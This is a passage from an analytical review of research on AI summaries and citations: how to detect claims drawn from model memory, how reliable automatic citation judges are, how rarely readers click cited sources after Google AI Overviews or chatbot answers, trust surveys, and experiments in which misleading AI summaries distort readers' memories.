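Removing a page can fail to show that a model used it. If the model learned a fact in training and the page also states it, the claim still appears after the page is removed, even if the model did use the page when it was there.

Abbas and colleagues avoided some of this problem by changing facts instead of removing them. They replaced a number, usually a date, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages. A claim that contained the false number came from the passages, and one that contained the original came from the model's memory. Across six small open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of classifiable claims came from memory. The four largest of these models cited a passage for 89% to 100% of the claims from memory, about as often as for the rest.

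The rates depend on how far the false date is from the true one. For the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, 8.5% of claims came from memory when the false date was 2 to 5 years off, and 17.6% when it was 120 to 200 years off. An absurd date probably makes a model less likely to follow the passage, so the result for the smaller change is a better guide to ordinary use. In about a quarter of cases, this model's output included both dates and a note that the source seemed wrong, which is more useful to a reader than giving either date without comment.

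Abbas and colleagues also report that an automatic support checker did no better than chance at identifying claims that came from the model's memory. They argue that this is unavoidable, because a model answering from memory picks a page that agrees with it. That reasoning holds for unaltered pages, which can fully support a claim whether it came from memory or from the page. It doesn't explain their result, because they had replaced the original date in every passage with a different one. The checker missed the contradiction between the claim and the page, so the result seems to reflect mainly a weakness in the checker.

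The best detector tested compared the model's confidence in the disputed number with and without the passages, but it mostly identified facts the model could produce without them. One model could produce 220 claims without any passages, but it followed the altered passage for 191 of them. Using this detector to flag claims would have mislabelled more of them than it corrected.

### Who contributed the idea

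The same problem arises when a person gives an AI a draft. In *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough*, Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026) tried to separate who wrote a sentence in a scientific paper's review from who had the idea in it. They started with 12,660 human reviews and had three models rewrite them, expand a few of each reviewer's criticisms into a full review, or review the papers from scratch.

GPT-4o then compared each rewritten or expanded sentence with the human text. It labelled a sentence "human" if its point followed fully from that text, "hybrid" if it followed in part and "AI" if it didn't follow at all. When GPT-4o had only polished a review, 91% of the sentences were human, 2% hybrid and 6% AI. When it had expanded a few criticisms, 27% were human, 69% hybrid and 4% AI. GPT-4o seems to add some new criticism even when asked only for better wording, though a few of these labels may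 be mistakes.

The label is much harder to work out without the human draft. Zou and colleagues trained a detector using only the paper, the sentence and its neighbours. It scored 92% to 94% on a measure that combines precision and recall, but only 66% to 68% after another model had rewritten the AI-written sentences in a plain style. Much of its original success had come from recognising AI writing style. A tool that keeps the draft could instead compare the two texts directly.

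### How far to trust an automatic judge

Most of the recent scores depend on a language model's judgment. Researchers use Cohen's kappa to measure how well such a judge agrees with people, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Gao and colleagues' judge reached 0.70 for citation recall and 0.53 for precision. Hirsch and colleagues' judge, which also had to name the type of error, reached 0.62, not far below the 0.71 between two human raters.

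Newer models still struggle to judge whether a citation supports its claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight judges on a deliberately hard set in which only 18% of the citations supported their claim. The judges scored between 0.65 and 0.75 at finding the supported citations, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, and the differences between them could be due to chance. GPT-5 mini was the best at the easier task of judging whether a page was relevant, with a score of 0.91, but it scored only 0.71 on support.

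A judge's errors can make progress look smaller than it is. Suppose a judge is right 85% of the time, both when the page supports the claim and when it doesn't. Gao and colleagues' judge was about that accurate for recall. A system with true recall of 50% would still score 50%, because the judge's mistakes would cancel out. But a system with true recall of 90% would score only 78% (0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15).

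Choosing answers by their automatic score can raise that score more than it raises human ratings. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. On one set of questions, the automatic score rose by 8.6 points, but the human score rose by only 4.6. The gap was smaller on the Reddit questions, where the automatic score rose by 10.2 points and the human score by 8.9.

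Judges also need a rule for how much inference to allow. Rashkin and colleagues allow some arithmetic and common sense. They discuss a source that gives the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a claim that the trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but a rater also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy. *CompareDR* (2026) allows several pages to support a claim jointly but instructs its judge not to "infer missing premises", so a judge that applied this strictly could reject the 558-minute claim.

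Neither rule is wrong, but readers would want to know which supported sentences are inferences, and a pass-or-fail score can't show this.

Omission is a more serious gap. Despite its name, citation recall doesn't measure how much of the source an answer includes. An answer consisting of one copied sentence and a link to its source scores 100% on both recall and precision. ChatGPT's citations fully backed 51% of its sentences on the Reddit questions, but its answers covered only 12% of the claims that Gao and colleagues drew from reference answers.

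*ReportBench* shows a similar gap in long reports. OpenAI's Deep Research matched its sources in 79% of its cited statements but found only 3.3% of the references in surveys by experts. That comparison is harsh, since its reports cited about ten works each and the figures imply that the surveys cited more than a hundred, so even a perfect choice of ten would have found less than a tenth of them. In *TaxoBench* (2026), which also used expert reference lists, the best of seven agents found 21% of the references.

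Reference lists can reveal missing papers but not a missing caveat, such as the drug trial's call for a larger trial.

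## Whether readers open the sources, and whom they trust and blame

Readers can use a cited page to catch errors in a summary only if they open it. Browsing records suggest that they rarely do, although the best-known figure is less exact than it looks.

### A month of browsing records

In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, studied the web use of 900 US adults in March 2025. The participants came from a panel that the polling company Ipsos recruits by home address to make it as representative as possible. They had agreed to let software track their browsing, and together they visited Google search pages 91,121 times.

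The researchers had the web addresses of those pages but had to reconstruct their contents. On 10 and 11 April they reran each search, noted whether an AI Overview appeared and saved up to three of its cited links. About 18% of searches produced an Overview. They then checked what each person had done after each search.

| Next step | Pages with an AI Overview | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
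| Clicked a source cited in the Overview | 1% | (none to click) |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

In the remaining cases, people ran another Google search or went to a site that wasn't in the results. A session counted as ended if the person left the browser for five seconds or more, perhaps to answer a message, so the 26% is a poor measure of how many people found what they needed in the Overview.

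These figures show a correlation, and Chapekis and colleagues accept that their data can't support a causal claim. Google shows Overviews more often for longer searches and for questions, and many questions need only a short answer. Someone who asks how many grams are in an ounce might not have clicked anything even without an Overview, since Google has put short extracts from web pages above its results for years.

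They did try to compare similar searches, using a regression that accounted for each search's length and wording and each person's habits. People were still less likely to click when an Overview appeared, but the gap depended on the search. If the model used a plain word count, its coefficients imply that the odds of a click with an Overview were about 46% lower for a three-keyword search and about 21% lower for a ten-word question. Overviews appear most often on long questions, so the simple comparison of 8% with 15% probably overstates the difference for those searches.

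The 1% figure for cited sources is even less certain. If 18% of the page visits had an Overview, it represents only about 160 clicks. The researchers may also have missed some clicks, because they saved three links per Overview, while the median Overview in Xu and colleagues' audit a year later had eight. The links they saved in April probably also differ from those people had seen up to six weeks earlier, since an Overview's links usually change from one day to the next.

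There could also be an error in the other direction, because the researchers counted a click on an ordinary result as a click on a cited source if the Overview also cited that result. The true share is probably above 1%, but adding all the clicks on ordinary results would bring the total to only 9%.

Browsing panels also miss some of what people do. In a similar study, Pew Research Center (2025) warned that its records might not cover work computers and didn't cover apps. Google disputed the click figures when Pew first published them in July 2025. According to PPC Land, a trade publication for marketers, the company objected to "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset."

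### An experiment that hid the Overviews

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, addressed the causal question by randomly assigning who would see Overviews. They wrote a Chrome extension that records people's searches and can change Google results pages. In January 2026 they recruited people in the United States through Prolific, accepting only those who mainly searched with Google, used Chrome as their only browser and had browsed actively in the previous 20 days. Of the 1,065 participants, 396 saw Google as usual and 374 saw it with every Overview hidden. The extension sent the other 295 to AI Mode for all their searches.

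When the extension hid an Overview, it moved the ordinary results up to fill the gap and recorded that Google would have shown one. Agarwal and Sen could therefore compare the two groups on searches that triggered an Overview, which the Pew researchers couldn't do. More than 95% of people in these two groups noticed no change to their results or weren't sure, so few could have adjusted their behaviour to suit the researchers. On searches that triggered no Overview, the groups clicked about equally often, as they should if the hidden Overviews were the only difference between them.

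Agarwal (2026) reports in *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* that, among searches that triggered an Overview, organic clicks (clicks on unpaid links) fell by 39.8%. Zero-click searches, which lead to no outside website, rose by 34.5%. These figures are from the June revision; the first draft, from April, gave the fall in organic clicks as 38%.

PPC Land gives the averages behind the revised figures. People made 0.62 organic clicks per search when the extension hid the Overview and 0.37 when it didn't. Zero-click searches rose from 54% with the Overview hidden to 73% with it shown, so the share of searches that led to any outside page fell from 46% to 27%. Searches that did lead somewhere averaged about 1.4 clicks in both groups. Overviews therefore seem to affect whether people leave Google but hardly affect how many pages they open once they do.

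That 27% is three times the 9% in Pew's panel. Pew counted only the next step after each page visit, while the extension recorded every click from a search, and the experiment's participants were all active desktop users. The relative drops are much closer: in Pew's data, clicks of either kind were 40% less common on pages with an Overview, and in the experiment, the share of searches leading to an outside page was 41% lower. The match is partly luck, given the differences between the studies, but it weakens the argument that Pew's result only reflects which searches trigger an Overview.

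Overviews appeared on about 41% of searches in the experiment. The group that saw them averaged 0.53 organic clicks across all its searches, roughly 16% below the 0.63 or so it would have had without them. Liz Reid, Google's head of search, has written that outside studies "inaccurately suggest dramatic declines" in traffic, according to the media trade publication Digiday. The experiment can't fully test Reid's claim, because Overviews didn't lead people to search more over two weeks but could still do so over months or years, which would affect total traffic.

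Almost all of the effect came from Overviews at the top of the page, where Google placed more than 87% of them. Hiding one of these raised organic clicks by 88%, but hiding one lower down made no difference. Google decides where each Overview goes, so Overviews at the top may appear for different kinds of questions than those lower down. The effect was clear for searches for information, which made up 71% of the total. It couldn't be distinguished from chance when people wanted a particular website or were shopping, but those groups were small. Agarwal and Sen had also planned a larger trial of about 1,500 people, according to their registration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026).

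Google has argued that people who click after reading an Overview are more interested in the page they open. If so, the clicks that Overviews prevent should be mostly brief, half-hearted visits. Agarwal and Sen found no meaningful difference between the groups in how often people returned to the results with the back button, how often they left within ten seconds or how long they stayed.

The two groups' opinions of their search results didn't differ either. At the end of the two weeks, participants rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it on five-point scales, and both groups averaged around 4. Overviews may still be useful, for example by saving a few seconds per search that nobody remembers two weeks later. More importantly for this report, the survey measured only people's impressions of the information and didn't test whether they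 had found correct answers.

The results for AI Mode are less reliable because many people in that group dropped out and some installed other extensions to get the ordinary results back. Those who stayed made 0.36 organic clicks per search, compared with 0.53 in the group that used Google as usual, and rated their satisfaction 1.14 points lower. The people who disliked AI Mode most were probably the most likely to leave, so the true drop in satisfaction may be larger. Being switched to AI Mode for every search is also more annoying than choosing it.

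The experiment counted visits to any outside website, whether or not the Overview had cited it, so it gives only an upper limit on how many people checked a source. In 73% of searches with an Overview, people had only the information on Google's own page.

### References in chatbots

Chatbots are harder to study, because researchers can't easily see what people do inside them. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, had 12 undergraduates use nine chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The students read answers to questions such as why leaves change colour in autumn, and judged their accuracy. The researchers didn't mention the references. Software recorded when the students moved the mouse over a reference, which often opens a short preview, and when they clicked one.

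Hover and click rates were below 25% for every chatbot. ChatGPT had the highest, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Yet the students mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5, even with chatbots whose references were poor. For example, Ouyang and Narechania rated Qwen's references the least accurate of the nine chatbots'.

The students had more reason than most people to check, because their task was to judge accuracy, but they may have felt they already knew why leaves turn red. The 12% is also hard to interpret, because the paper's main text doesn't explain whether the rates are shares of answers or of individual references. ChatGPT gave 9.5 references per answer on average. If the students clicked 12% of them, they opened about one page per answer, which would be quite diligent. If they clicked a reference in 12% of answers, they mostly trusted ChatGPT without opening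 its references.

Ouyang and Narechania describe their study as preliminary and interpret it as a sign that people accept answers that sound plausible. It involved only 12 students and used chatbots from July 2025, so it adds only a little support to the Google results. It does suggest that people may not use references even when they are placed inside the text. Later experiments have tested whether better displays help.

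### The Washington Post's own AI answers

The strongest evidence against a simple decline comes from The Washington Post. Before launching its AI search tool, Ask The Post AI, the newspaper tested it on readers of its website between 1 October and 7 November 2024. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, analysed the records of 37,561 people, about 35 times as many as took part in Agarwal and Sen's experiment.

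The Post assigned readers at random when they first used the site's search box. One group of 26,639 got an ordinary list of articles. The other 10,922 got the same kind of list below an AI answer that cited up to five articles. Both groups searched the same archive.

People with AI answers searched 29% more often and opened 18% fewer articles per search, so they opened 6% more articles per person (1.29 × 0.82 ≈ 1.06). They were 21 percentage points less likely to click an ordinary result straight after a search, and 14 points more likely to open an article that the answer had cited. In both groups, about 21% of searches ended the visit, so there was no sign of the early exits that Pew found on Google.

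The 14-point shift looks very different from Pew's 1%, but some of it may come from how Lee and colleagues counted. They treated an article as a cited source if an AI answer had cited it earlier in the same visit, even if the reader then opened it from the ordinary list. The same click could therefore count as ordinary in the first group and as cited in the second. The increase in total reading doesn't depend on this counting method, and it shows that AI answers don't always reduce the number of articles people open.

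Lee and colleagues mainly studied what the readers had in common. Critics of personalised news worry that it confines people to a few subjects and leaves them with little shared knowledge. To test this, the researchers used software to divide each of the Post's articles among 58 topics in proportion to its content. They defined "shared information" as the 14 topics that reached the most readers in the group without AI answers. An article that was 60% about those topics added 0.6 to a reader's total.

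An AI answer shown on the screen counted as much as an article the reader had opened. Counted this way, shared information rose 69%, from 0.676 to 1.144 per reader. The share of readers who came across at least one item mainly about a shared topic rose from 37% to 55%.

The range of topics widened as well. Lee and colleagues measured it with the effective number of topics, which takes account of how evenly a person's reading is spread. If p is the share of someone's reading that goes to each topic, the formula is

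effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Someone who divides their reading equally among four topics scores 4, while someone who gives 70% to one topic and 10% to each of three others scores about 2.6. The average score rose from 4.58 without AI answers to 5.55 with them, and the ten most popular topics made up 36.7% of the typical reader's total instead of 40.7%. Readers thus had more in common and also read about a wider range of topics.

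Most of this came from the answers themselves. When Lee and colleagues counted only the articles people opened, the range of topics per reader did not differ significantly between the groups. The share of readers who opened an article mainly about a shared topic was slightly lower with AI answers (35.1%, compared with 36.9% without). The gain in shared information also depends on how much an answer counts relative to an article. If a displayed answer counted as half an article, the 69% would be very roughly 40%. Still, total consumption also rose when Lee and colleagues measured it in words or time spent, so the direction of the result seems to hold.

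The study measured the answers' topics but didn't test whether the answers were faithful to the articles. Lee and colleagues worked out an answer's topics by averaging those of the articles it cited, without analysing the answer's text. An answer that got the inflation rate wrong would therefore have scored the same as a correct one that cited the same articles. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that a summary may leave out qualifications or hide disagreements.

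This matters for the additional readers who raised reach from 37% to 55%. They came across a shared topic in an AI answer without opening any article mainly about such a topic. They may have learned something true and useful that they would otherwise have missed. But if the AI added a claim, they were unlikely to have read the article that could have helped them notice the addition.

The result also may not apply to Google. The Post's readers had already chosen to visit a newspaper, and every link led to another page on the same site. If an answer made them curious enough to search again, the Post had another chance to show them an article. On Google or Perplexity, a follow-up search keeps the reader on that service and may not bring any publisher a visit. Lee and colleagues make the same point.

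The Post designed the test, and the share of readers assigned to AI answers varied from day to day. The groups had small but statistically significant differences before their first search. Adjusting for those differences barely changed the results, so they are probably not a serious problem. The experiment is good evidence that readers' behaviour depends on who runs the search and what the links lead to. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people were also shown links to sources, but opened fewer pages overall.

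### What people say about their own clicking

Surveys give a more flattering picture of how often people open sources. For its *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, asked people in six countries about AI answers in search results. A year later, it asked about chatbots for *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of its Digital News Report. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) highlighted another figure from the 2026 survey. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes people's answers in a British study.

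| Source | Claim about clicking | Among whom | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute, 2025 | Always or often click the links in AI search answers | People who had seen such an answer that week | 33% |
| Reuters Institute, 2026 | Always or often click from a chatbot to a news source | Everyone surveyed in 27 markets | 4% |
| GIJN | The same | People who use chatbots for news | 42% |
| Reeves | Would click at least one media link | People using Google with an AI Overview | 34% |
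| Reeves | The same | ChatGPT users | 26% |

The 4% and the 42% come from the same answers. Only 9% of people in the 27 markets used chatbots for news, and 42% of 9% is about 4%. The 4% is useful to publishers estimating how many visitors chatbots might send them, but it isn't the share of chatbot users who check sources. Nor does comparing it with the 19% for search engines show that chatbot users click less, because many more people use search engines for news.

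People probably overestimate how often they open sources. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* called its findings "broadly in line" with Pew's tracking data, but they suggest a much higher click rate. If a third of people clicked "often", and that meant only one time in five, the overall rate would be nearly 7% even if nobody else ever clicked. Pew recorded 1%. Some of the gap may arise because the surveys covered different people and heavy users may click less than others.

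Amy Ross Arguedas, who co-wrote the 2026 report, gives two reasons for this in the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026). People may not remember what they did, and they may give the answer that sounds more responsible. The second seems especially likely here, because most people feel they ought to check sources.

Self-reports are more useful for comparing groups who answered the same question, as long as the groups exaggerate by similar amounts. Press Gazette, a trade publication for British journalists, reports that 56% of people who use chatbots for news in South Korea said they always or often click through, compared with 26% in Denmark. Part of that gap may reflect differences in how people in the two countries answer surveys.

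Surveys can also show why people click, which browsing records can't. In the 2026 Reuters Institute survey, 51% of chatbot users who clicked through wanted more detail, compared with 59% of search users and 60% of social media users. Chatbot users were more likely than the other two groups to want to verify the news or learn about its source. Some people seem to treat a chatbot's answer with more suspicion than a list of links. But people who use chatbots for news are an unusual group, since they tend to follow the news closely already.

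### Trust in an answer and in its sources

Across the countries in the 2026 Reuters Institute survey, 20% of people trusted news from AI chatbots, while 37% trusted most news most of the time. Trust in chatbot news was 44% among chatbot users and 17% among everyone else. Good experiences may have led users to trust chatbots, but people who already trusted them are also more likely to have become users, and the survey can't separate the two effects. Press Gazette reported that only 6% of people in Britain trusted AI answers.

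AI answers in search results did better. In the six-country survey from 2025, half of the people who had seen these answers said they trusted them. Many cited speed and convenience, or a belief that AI draws on vast amounts of information. Some said they checked important answers elsewhere, particularly on health or politics.

Of those who trusted the answers, 46% also said they often clicked the links, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. If people mainly used links to catch errors, those who distrusted the answers should click more often. People who trust the answers may be clicking to read more about something they already believe. The Reuters Institute suggests another explanation, that people who click find that the page matches the answer and come to trust it more. The people most suspicious of AI answers seem to be the least likely to check them, perhaps because they ignore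 the answers altogether.

Google has an interest in the results of these surveys. Cherwell (2026), an Oxford student newspaper, reports that the Google News Initiative helps fund research at the Reuters Institute, including the Digital News Report. There is no obvious sign that this funding affected the findings, several of which are awkward for Google.

The Association of Online Publishers, a British trade body for news and magazine companies, has the opposite interest. It paid for an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in the UK, commissioning the study from the consultancy DJB Strategies (Reeves, *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve*, 2026). A later comment piece in Press Gazette, *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026), presents results from the survey.

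More than 90% of people who completely trusted a source also trusted an AI answer that cited it, compared with about 25% of those who felt neutral about the source and about 10% of those who completely distrusted it. Reeves takes this as proof that citing a respected publisher makes an AI answer more credible. It may well do so, but the survey doesn't show how much of the difference the publisher's name causes. A person who trusts the BBC completely may be more trusting in general, and might also trust an AI answer that cited no source. An experiment could settle this by showing everyone the same answer and randomly varying the publisher named beside it.

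Judging an answer by its sources makes some sense, because a claim that really comes from a careful newspaper is more likely to be true than one from an anonymous blog. But in Xu and colleagues' audit, Overviews that cited more credible sites were hardly more faithful to them. A publisher's good reputation is therefore a reason to believe the claims that came from it, but does little to help readers identify those claims. The reputation can lend as much credibility to a model's addition as to a claim from the article.

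People who trust a source may also see less need to open it. In the survey for the publishers' association, about a third of people who completely trusted the cited source said they would stop at the answer, as did about a third of those who completely distrusted it. Almost half of those who trusted a source at least somewhat said they would click a link. People were reporting what they intended to do, so they probably click less often than this. In the same survey, an Overview made people an estimated 18% less willing to click, less than half the effect Agarwal and Sen measured.

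Some of this confidence may come from misunderstanding the technology. In the same survey, 37% of people didn't realise that AI tools sometimes invent information or sources. Regular use didn't seem to make people more careful. Nearly 40% of daily AI Mode users ended their search there, compared with around a quarter of those who used it about once a month. Frequent users may be complacent, but they may also have learned that the answers are good enough for their purposes, or they may ask simpler questions.

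### Who gets the blame for an error

When an AI summary misstates a news story, the publisher's name often appears beside the mistake. In 2025, the BBC surveyed 2,000 people in the UK about who should be responsible for such errors. Ponsford (2025), in *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong*, reports that 36% thought AI companies should ensure the quality of the answers, and 31% thought the government or regulators should set and enforce the rules. Another 23% said news providers should be responsible for content associated with their name, even if an AI summary had introduced the error.

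In what seems to have been a separate question, 35% agreed that the news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news. That is 12 points higher than the 23%, which suggests that the wording affected the answers a good deal. Some people agree with almost any reasonable-sounding survey statement, and fewer may choose news providers when AI companies and regulators are also options. The BBC describes the 35% as people's instinctive reaction, which seems fair.

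Blaming the publisher for an AI's mistake is understandable, even if it sounds unfair. Someone who knew what the trade union leader had really said about pay cuts, and then saw Perplexity's altered quotation with a link to the BBC, would reasonably suspect the BBC of the misquotation. They would have to open the article to find out that Perplexity had changed the words.

The BBC concludes from its survey that an AI error can damage confidence in the news outlet as well as in the AI tool. The BBC has an obvious interest in that conclusion, because these tools often misstate its work. The survey asked people who should be responsible for errors, and their answers don't show whether they would trust the BBC less. Someone could hold the BBC partly responsible and trust its journalism no less, or blame the AI company and still come away with a vague sense that the BBC had got something wrong.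 Measuring the damage would require showing some people a faulty summary with the BBC's name on it and others an accurate one, then comparing how much the two groups trust the BBC.

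## What summaries do to memory and opinion

Someone who reads an AI summary may repeat its claims days later, in a meeting or to a friend. By then they have to rely on memory to know which sentences had a link.

### Losing track of where a claim came from

Source monitoring is psychologists' term for working out where a memory came from. BBC Science Focus' *AI has probably already faked one of your memories* describes the source as one piece of information that people store with the rest of an experience. The memory of the source can fade while the rest survives. A patient may remember that a drug is well tolerated but forget whether they learned it from a doctor, a leaflet or a phone.

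An unmarked summary makes source monitoring harder because the reader never learned which claims the model added. At best, they can remember seeing a claim in an AI answer that cited the BBC. If they later forget about the AI, they will remember the claim as something the BBC reported. A researcher quoted in *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it*, a column on the MIT Media Lab's website, similarly says that people who want to deceive others don't need to forge a copy of the New York Times website if they can convince them that they once read something there.

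Memories of the content can change too. In the misinformation effect, false details encountered after an event change how people remember it. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), a blog post, recounts the two classic studies. In 1974, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going. People gave higher estimates when the question used the word "smashed" rather than "hit" or "contacted". A week later, those who had heard "smashed" were also more likely to remember broken glass, though the film showed none.

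In 1978, Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns reported five experiments and a pilot with 1,242 people in total. Participants watched slides of a car hitting a pedestrian at a junction, and some then received false information, such as a mention of a yield sign when the slides had shown a stop sign. The false information made them less accurate on later tests, especially when they received it just before the test. The researchers concluded that people integrate what they learn after an event into their memory of it.

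However, a wrong answer on a test doesn't necessarily mean that the false detail replaced a true one. People might also choose that answer because they never noticed the sign and learned about it only from the later information, or because they remember both versions and trust the written one more.

### The stop sign, with an AI summary

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) updated the road-sign experiment in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*. They used two nearly identical 25-second animated clips of a red car turning at a junction and hitting a pedestrian, one with a stop sign and the other with a yield sign.

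Sim and colleagues first tested how well AI could describe the clips. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarised each clip five times, with instructions to be factual and neutral, avoid speculation and write at least 300 words. All 20 summaries contained mistakes, from 7 to 21 each, and 19 failed to mention that the car hit the pedestrian. On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the event's central details. Critical inaccuracies appeared in 65% of the summaries, and invented material, such as extra vehicles, appeared in 60%. According to one summary, the pedestrian never entered the road.

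These results are terrible for such a simple clip, but they are weak evidence about summaries of text. Interpreting moving images is a different task, and Flash-Lite is one of Google's smaller models. The length requirement may also have led the model to invent details, since 300 words is a lot for a 25-second clip in which only one important thing happens.

In the memory experiment, participants watched one of the clips, returned 24 to 48 hours later to read a summary, and then answered 12 two-choice questions. On the question about which sign the car had approached, people who had read an accurate summary were right 83.6% of the time, compared with 44.8% for those who had read a misleading one.

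Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) puts the number of participants at 331. SmarterArticles reports that 331 people finished both sessions and 328 remained after attention checks, so the discrepancy is trivial. A larger difference is that Neuroscience News presents the 83.6% and 44.8% as recall of "key scene details", when both figures refer only to the question about the sign. When asked whether the scene took place by day or at night, participants were right 96.6% of the time.

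The researchers made the misleading summaries by editing AI summaries. They removed sentences about the details that differed between the clips and inserted AI-written text about the wrong sign. The experiment therefore shows how a believable error affects a reader's memory. It doesn't show how often real summaries contain such errors, or whether people would forget the collision if a summary left it out.

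The gap of nearly 39 points also combines the harm from a misleading summary with the help from an accurate one. Suppose everyone either followed the summary, remembered the sign and ignored the summary, or guessed. Those who followed the summary would be right after an accurate one and wrong after a misleading one, so they would account for the whole gap. On this model, about 39% followed the summary, 28% remembered the sign and 33% guessed.

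If the summary had left out the sign, those 39% would have had to guess or rely on memory. They would have been right at least half the time, which would have put overall accuracy between 64% and 84%. The misleading summary therefore lowered accuracy by 19 to 39 points compared with a summary that didn't mention the sign. Even 19 points is a large drop, but measuring the damage directly would have required a third group whose summary left out the sign.

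Sim and colleagues told some participants that AI had written the summary and others that a person had. The error rate was about the same either way, and people's trust in AI and familiarity with it made no clear difference. Neuroscience News concludes that knowing about the AI offered "zero cognitive defense", which goes too far for a study of this size. If the groups were roughly equal in size, only about 80 people in each read a misleading summary, so what they were told could have changed their accuracy by as much as 15 points without the study reliably detecting it.

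The result still weakens the common argument that AI can be used in sensitive work because a person will catch its mistakes. Some American police officers already file reports that software drafted from body-camera audio. An officer who checks such a draft the next day might adopt its errors instead of correcting them.

In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (2026), Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues had 432 participants read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, 24 hours later, an AI-generated report of it. Errors in the report distorted participants' memory and perceptions of the incident. The team's conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), reports that two safeguards, including active review, gave partial protection, so checking a draft seems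 to help but not to prevent all of the distortion.

### Reading a summary or talking to a chatbot

In *Slip Through the Chat*, researchers at MIT compared misleading AI summaries with misleading chatbot conversations. They had 180 people read three articles, about a shoplifting case in the UK, funding for drug development and Thai politics after the 2023 election. They then randomly divided the participants into five groups of 36. One group had only the articles, two read AI summaries, and two discussed the articles with a chatbot. In each of these pairs, the AI was honest with one group and misleading with the other.

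The misleading chatbot had a much stronger effect, with its group forming 2.92 times as many false memories as the group that had only the articles. That ratio doesn't show how common false memories were, since a rise from 3% to 9% and a rise from 20% to 58% would both give a ratio of about three. Groups of 36 are also too small to estimate the ratio precisely.

A conversation may have more effect than a summary because the chatbot can repeat a false detail in several replies, and people have to think about that detail to respond. They may also spend longer on the conversation. But someone talking to a real chatbot can ask where a claim came from, which they can't do with a printed summary.

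People who received misleading summaries or chats also remembered less of the real information and were less confident in what they did remember correctly, according to the Deccan Herald's version of the same column. A single false addition could therefore weaken a reader's memory of the accurate information as well as create a false belief.

In an earlier MIT experiment on how long false memories last, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a video of a crime and then questioned them through a survey or a chatbot (*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*). Some questions were misleading, such as one about a security camera near where the robbers had parked, though no car appeared in the video. About a third of those asked such questions later remembered the robbers arriving by car, and this false memory persisted a week later. Because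 the chatbot was acting as an interviewer, the experiment doesn't establish how long people would remember an error from a summary.

### Better recall of history

The same influence can be useful when a summary is accurate. Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) found in *Generating the Past* that readers learned more facts from AI summaries of history than from texts written by people.

In the first study, 193 people read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when about 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. Some read a text adapted from an expert blog at the University of Washington, and the others read a summary by GPT-4o. The second study, with about 1,900 participants, compared GPT-4o with Wikipedia and added a second event, the 1968 student protests that led American universities to set up Ethnic Studies departments.

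Readers of the AI summaries scored higher in both studies, by 0.48 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve, the average reader of an AI summary would have done better than about 68% of those who read the human text. The benefit appeared across levels of income, education and digital literacy. Telling people that AI had written the text made no significant difference to their scores.

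The first study gave the AI summaries an advantage because the researchers supplied GPT-4o with the five test questions and their answers and told it to include that information. The second study was fairer because ChatGPT wrote the questions from facts that appeared in all the versions. The researchers then chose three questions per event. The benefit was the same size in both studies, which makes it more likely that the summaries' style helped. The AI summaries tended to have shorter sentences than Wikipedia and scored better on standard measures of readability.

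Both studies tested recall immediately after reading, so they can't show whether anyone still knew more a month later. The summaries they tested contained the right answers, so the results support using accurate summaries for learning, and it would be a mistake to stop using them just because false ones mislead. But a clear style that helps people remember a true claim could presumably also help them remember a claim the model added. The questions covered only the events, so nobody had to remember which source a fact came from.

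### Accurate summaries that change opinions

A reader can learn the right facts from a summary and still come away with a slanted view. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) reports what seems to be the same large experiment, with the same events and 1,912 participants. GPT-4o had written default, liberal and conservative summaries, all factually accurate. After reading about each event, people gave their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate.

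On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), readers' opinions averaged 3.47 after Wikipedia, 3.57 after the default summaries, 3.67 after the liberal ones and 3.36 after the conservative ones. The difference between Wikipedia and the default summaries is equivalent to one reader in ten moving a full step, for example from moderate to somewhat liberal. The liberal summaries influenced liberals, moderates and conservatives, while the conservative summaries had a clear effect only on conservatives.

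Karell and colleagues acknowledge that Wikipedia isn't a neutral baseline, so the default result shows only that GPT-4o's text led to more liberal answers than Wikipedia's. Both events were also protests, and newer models may frame them differently. More strikingly, accurate summaries of the same events could leave average opinions about 0.3 points apart.

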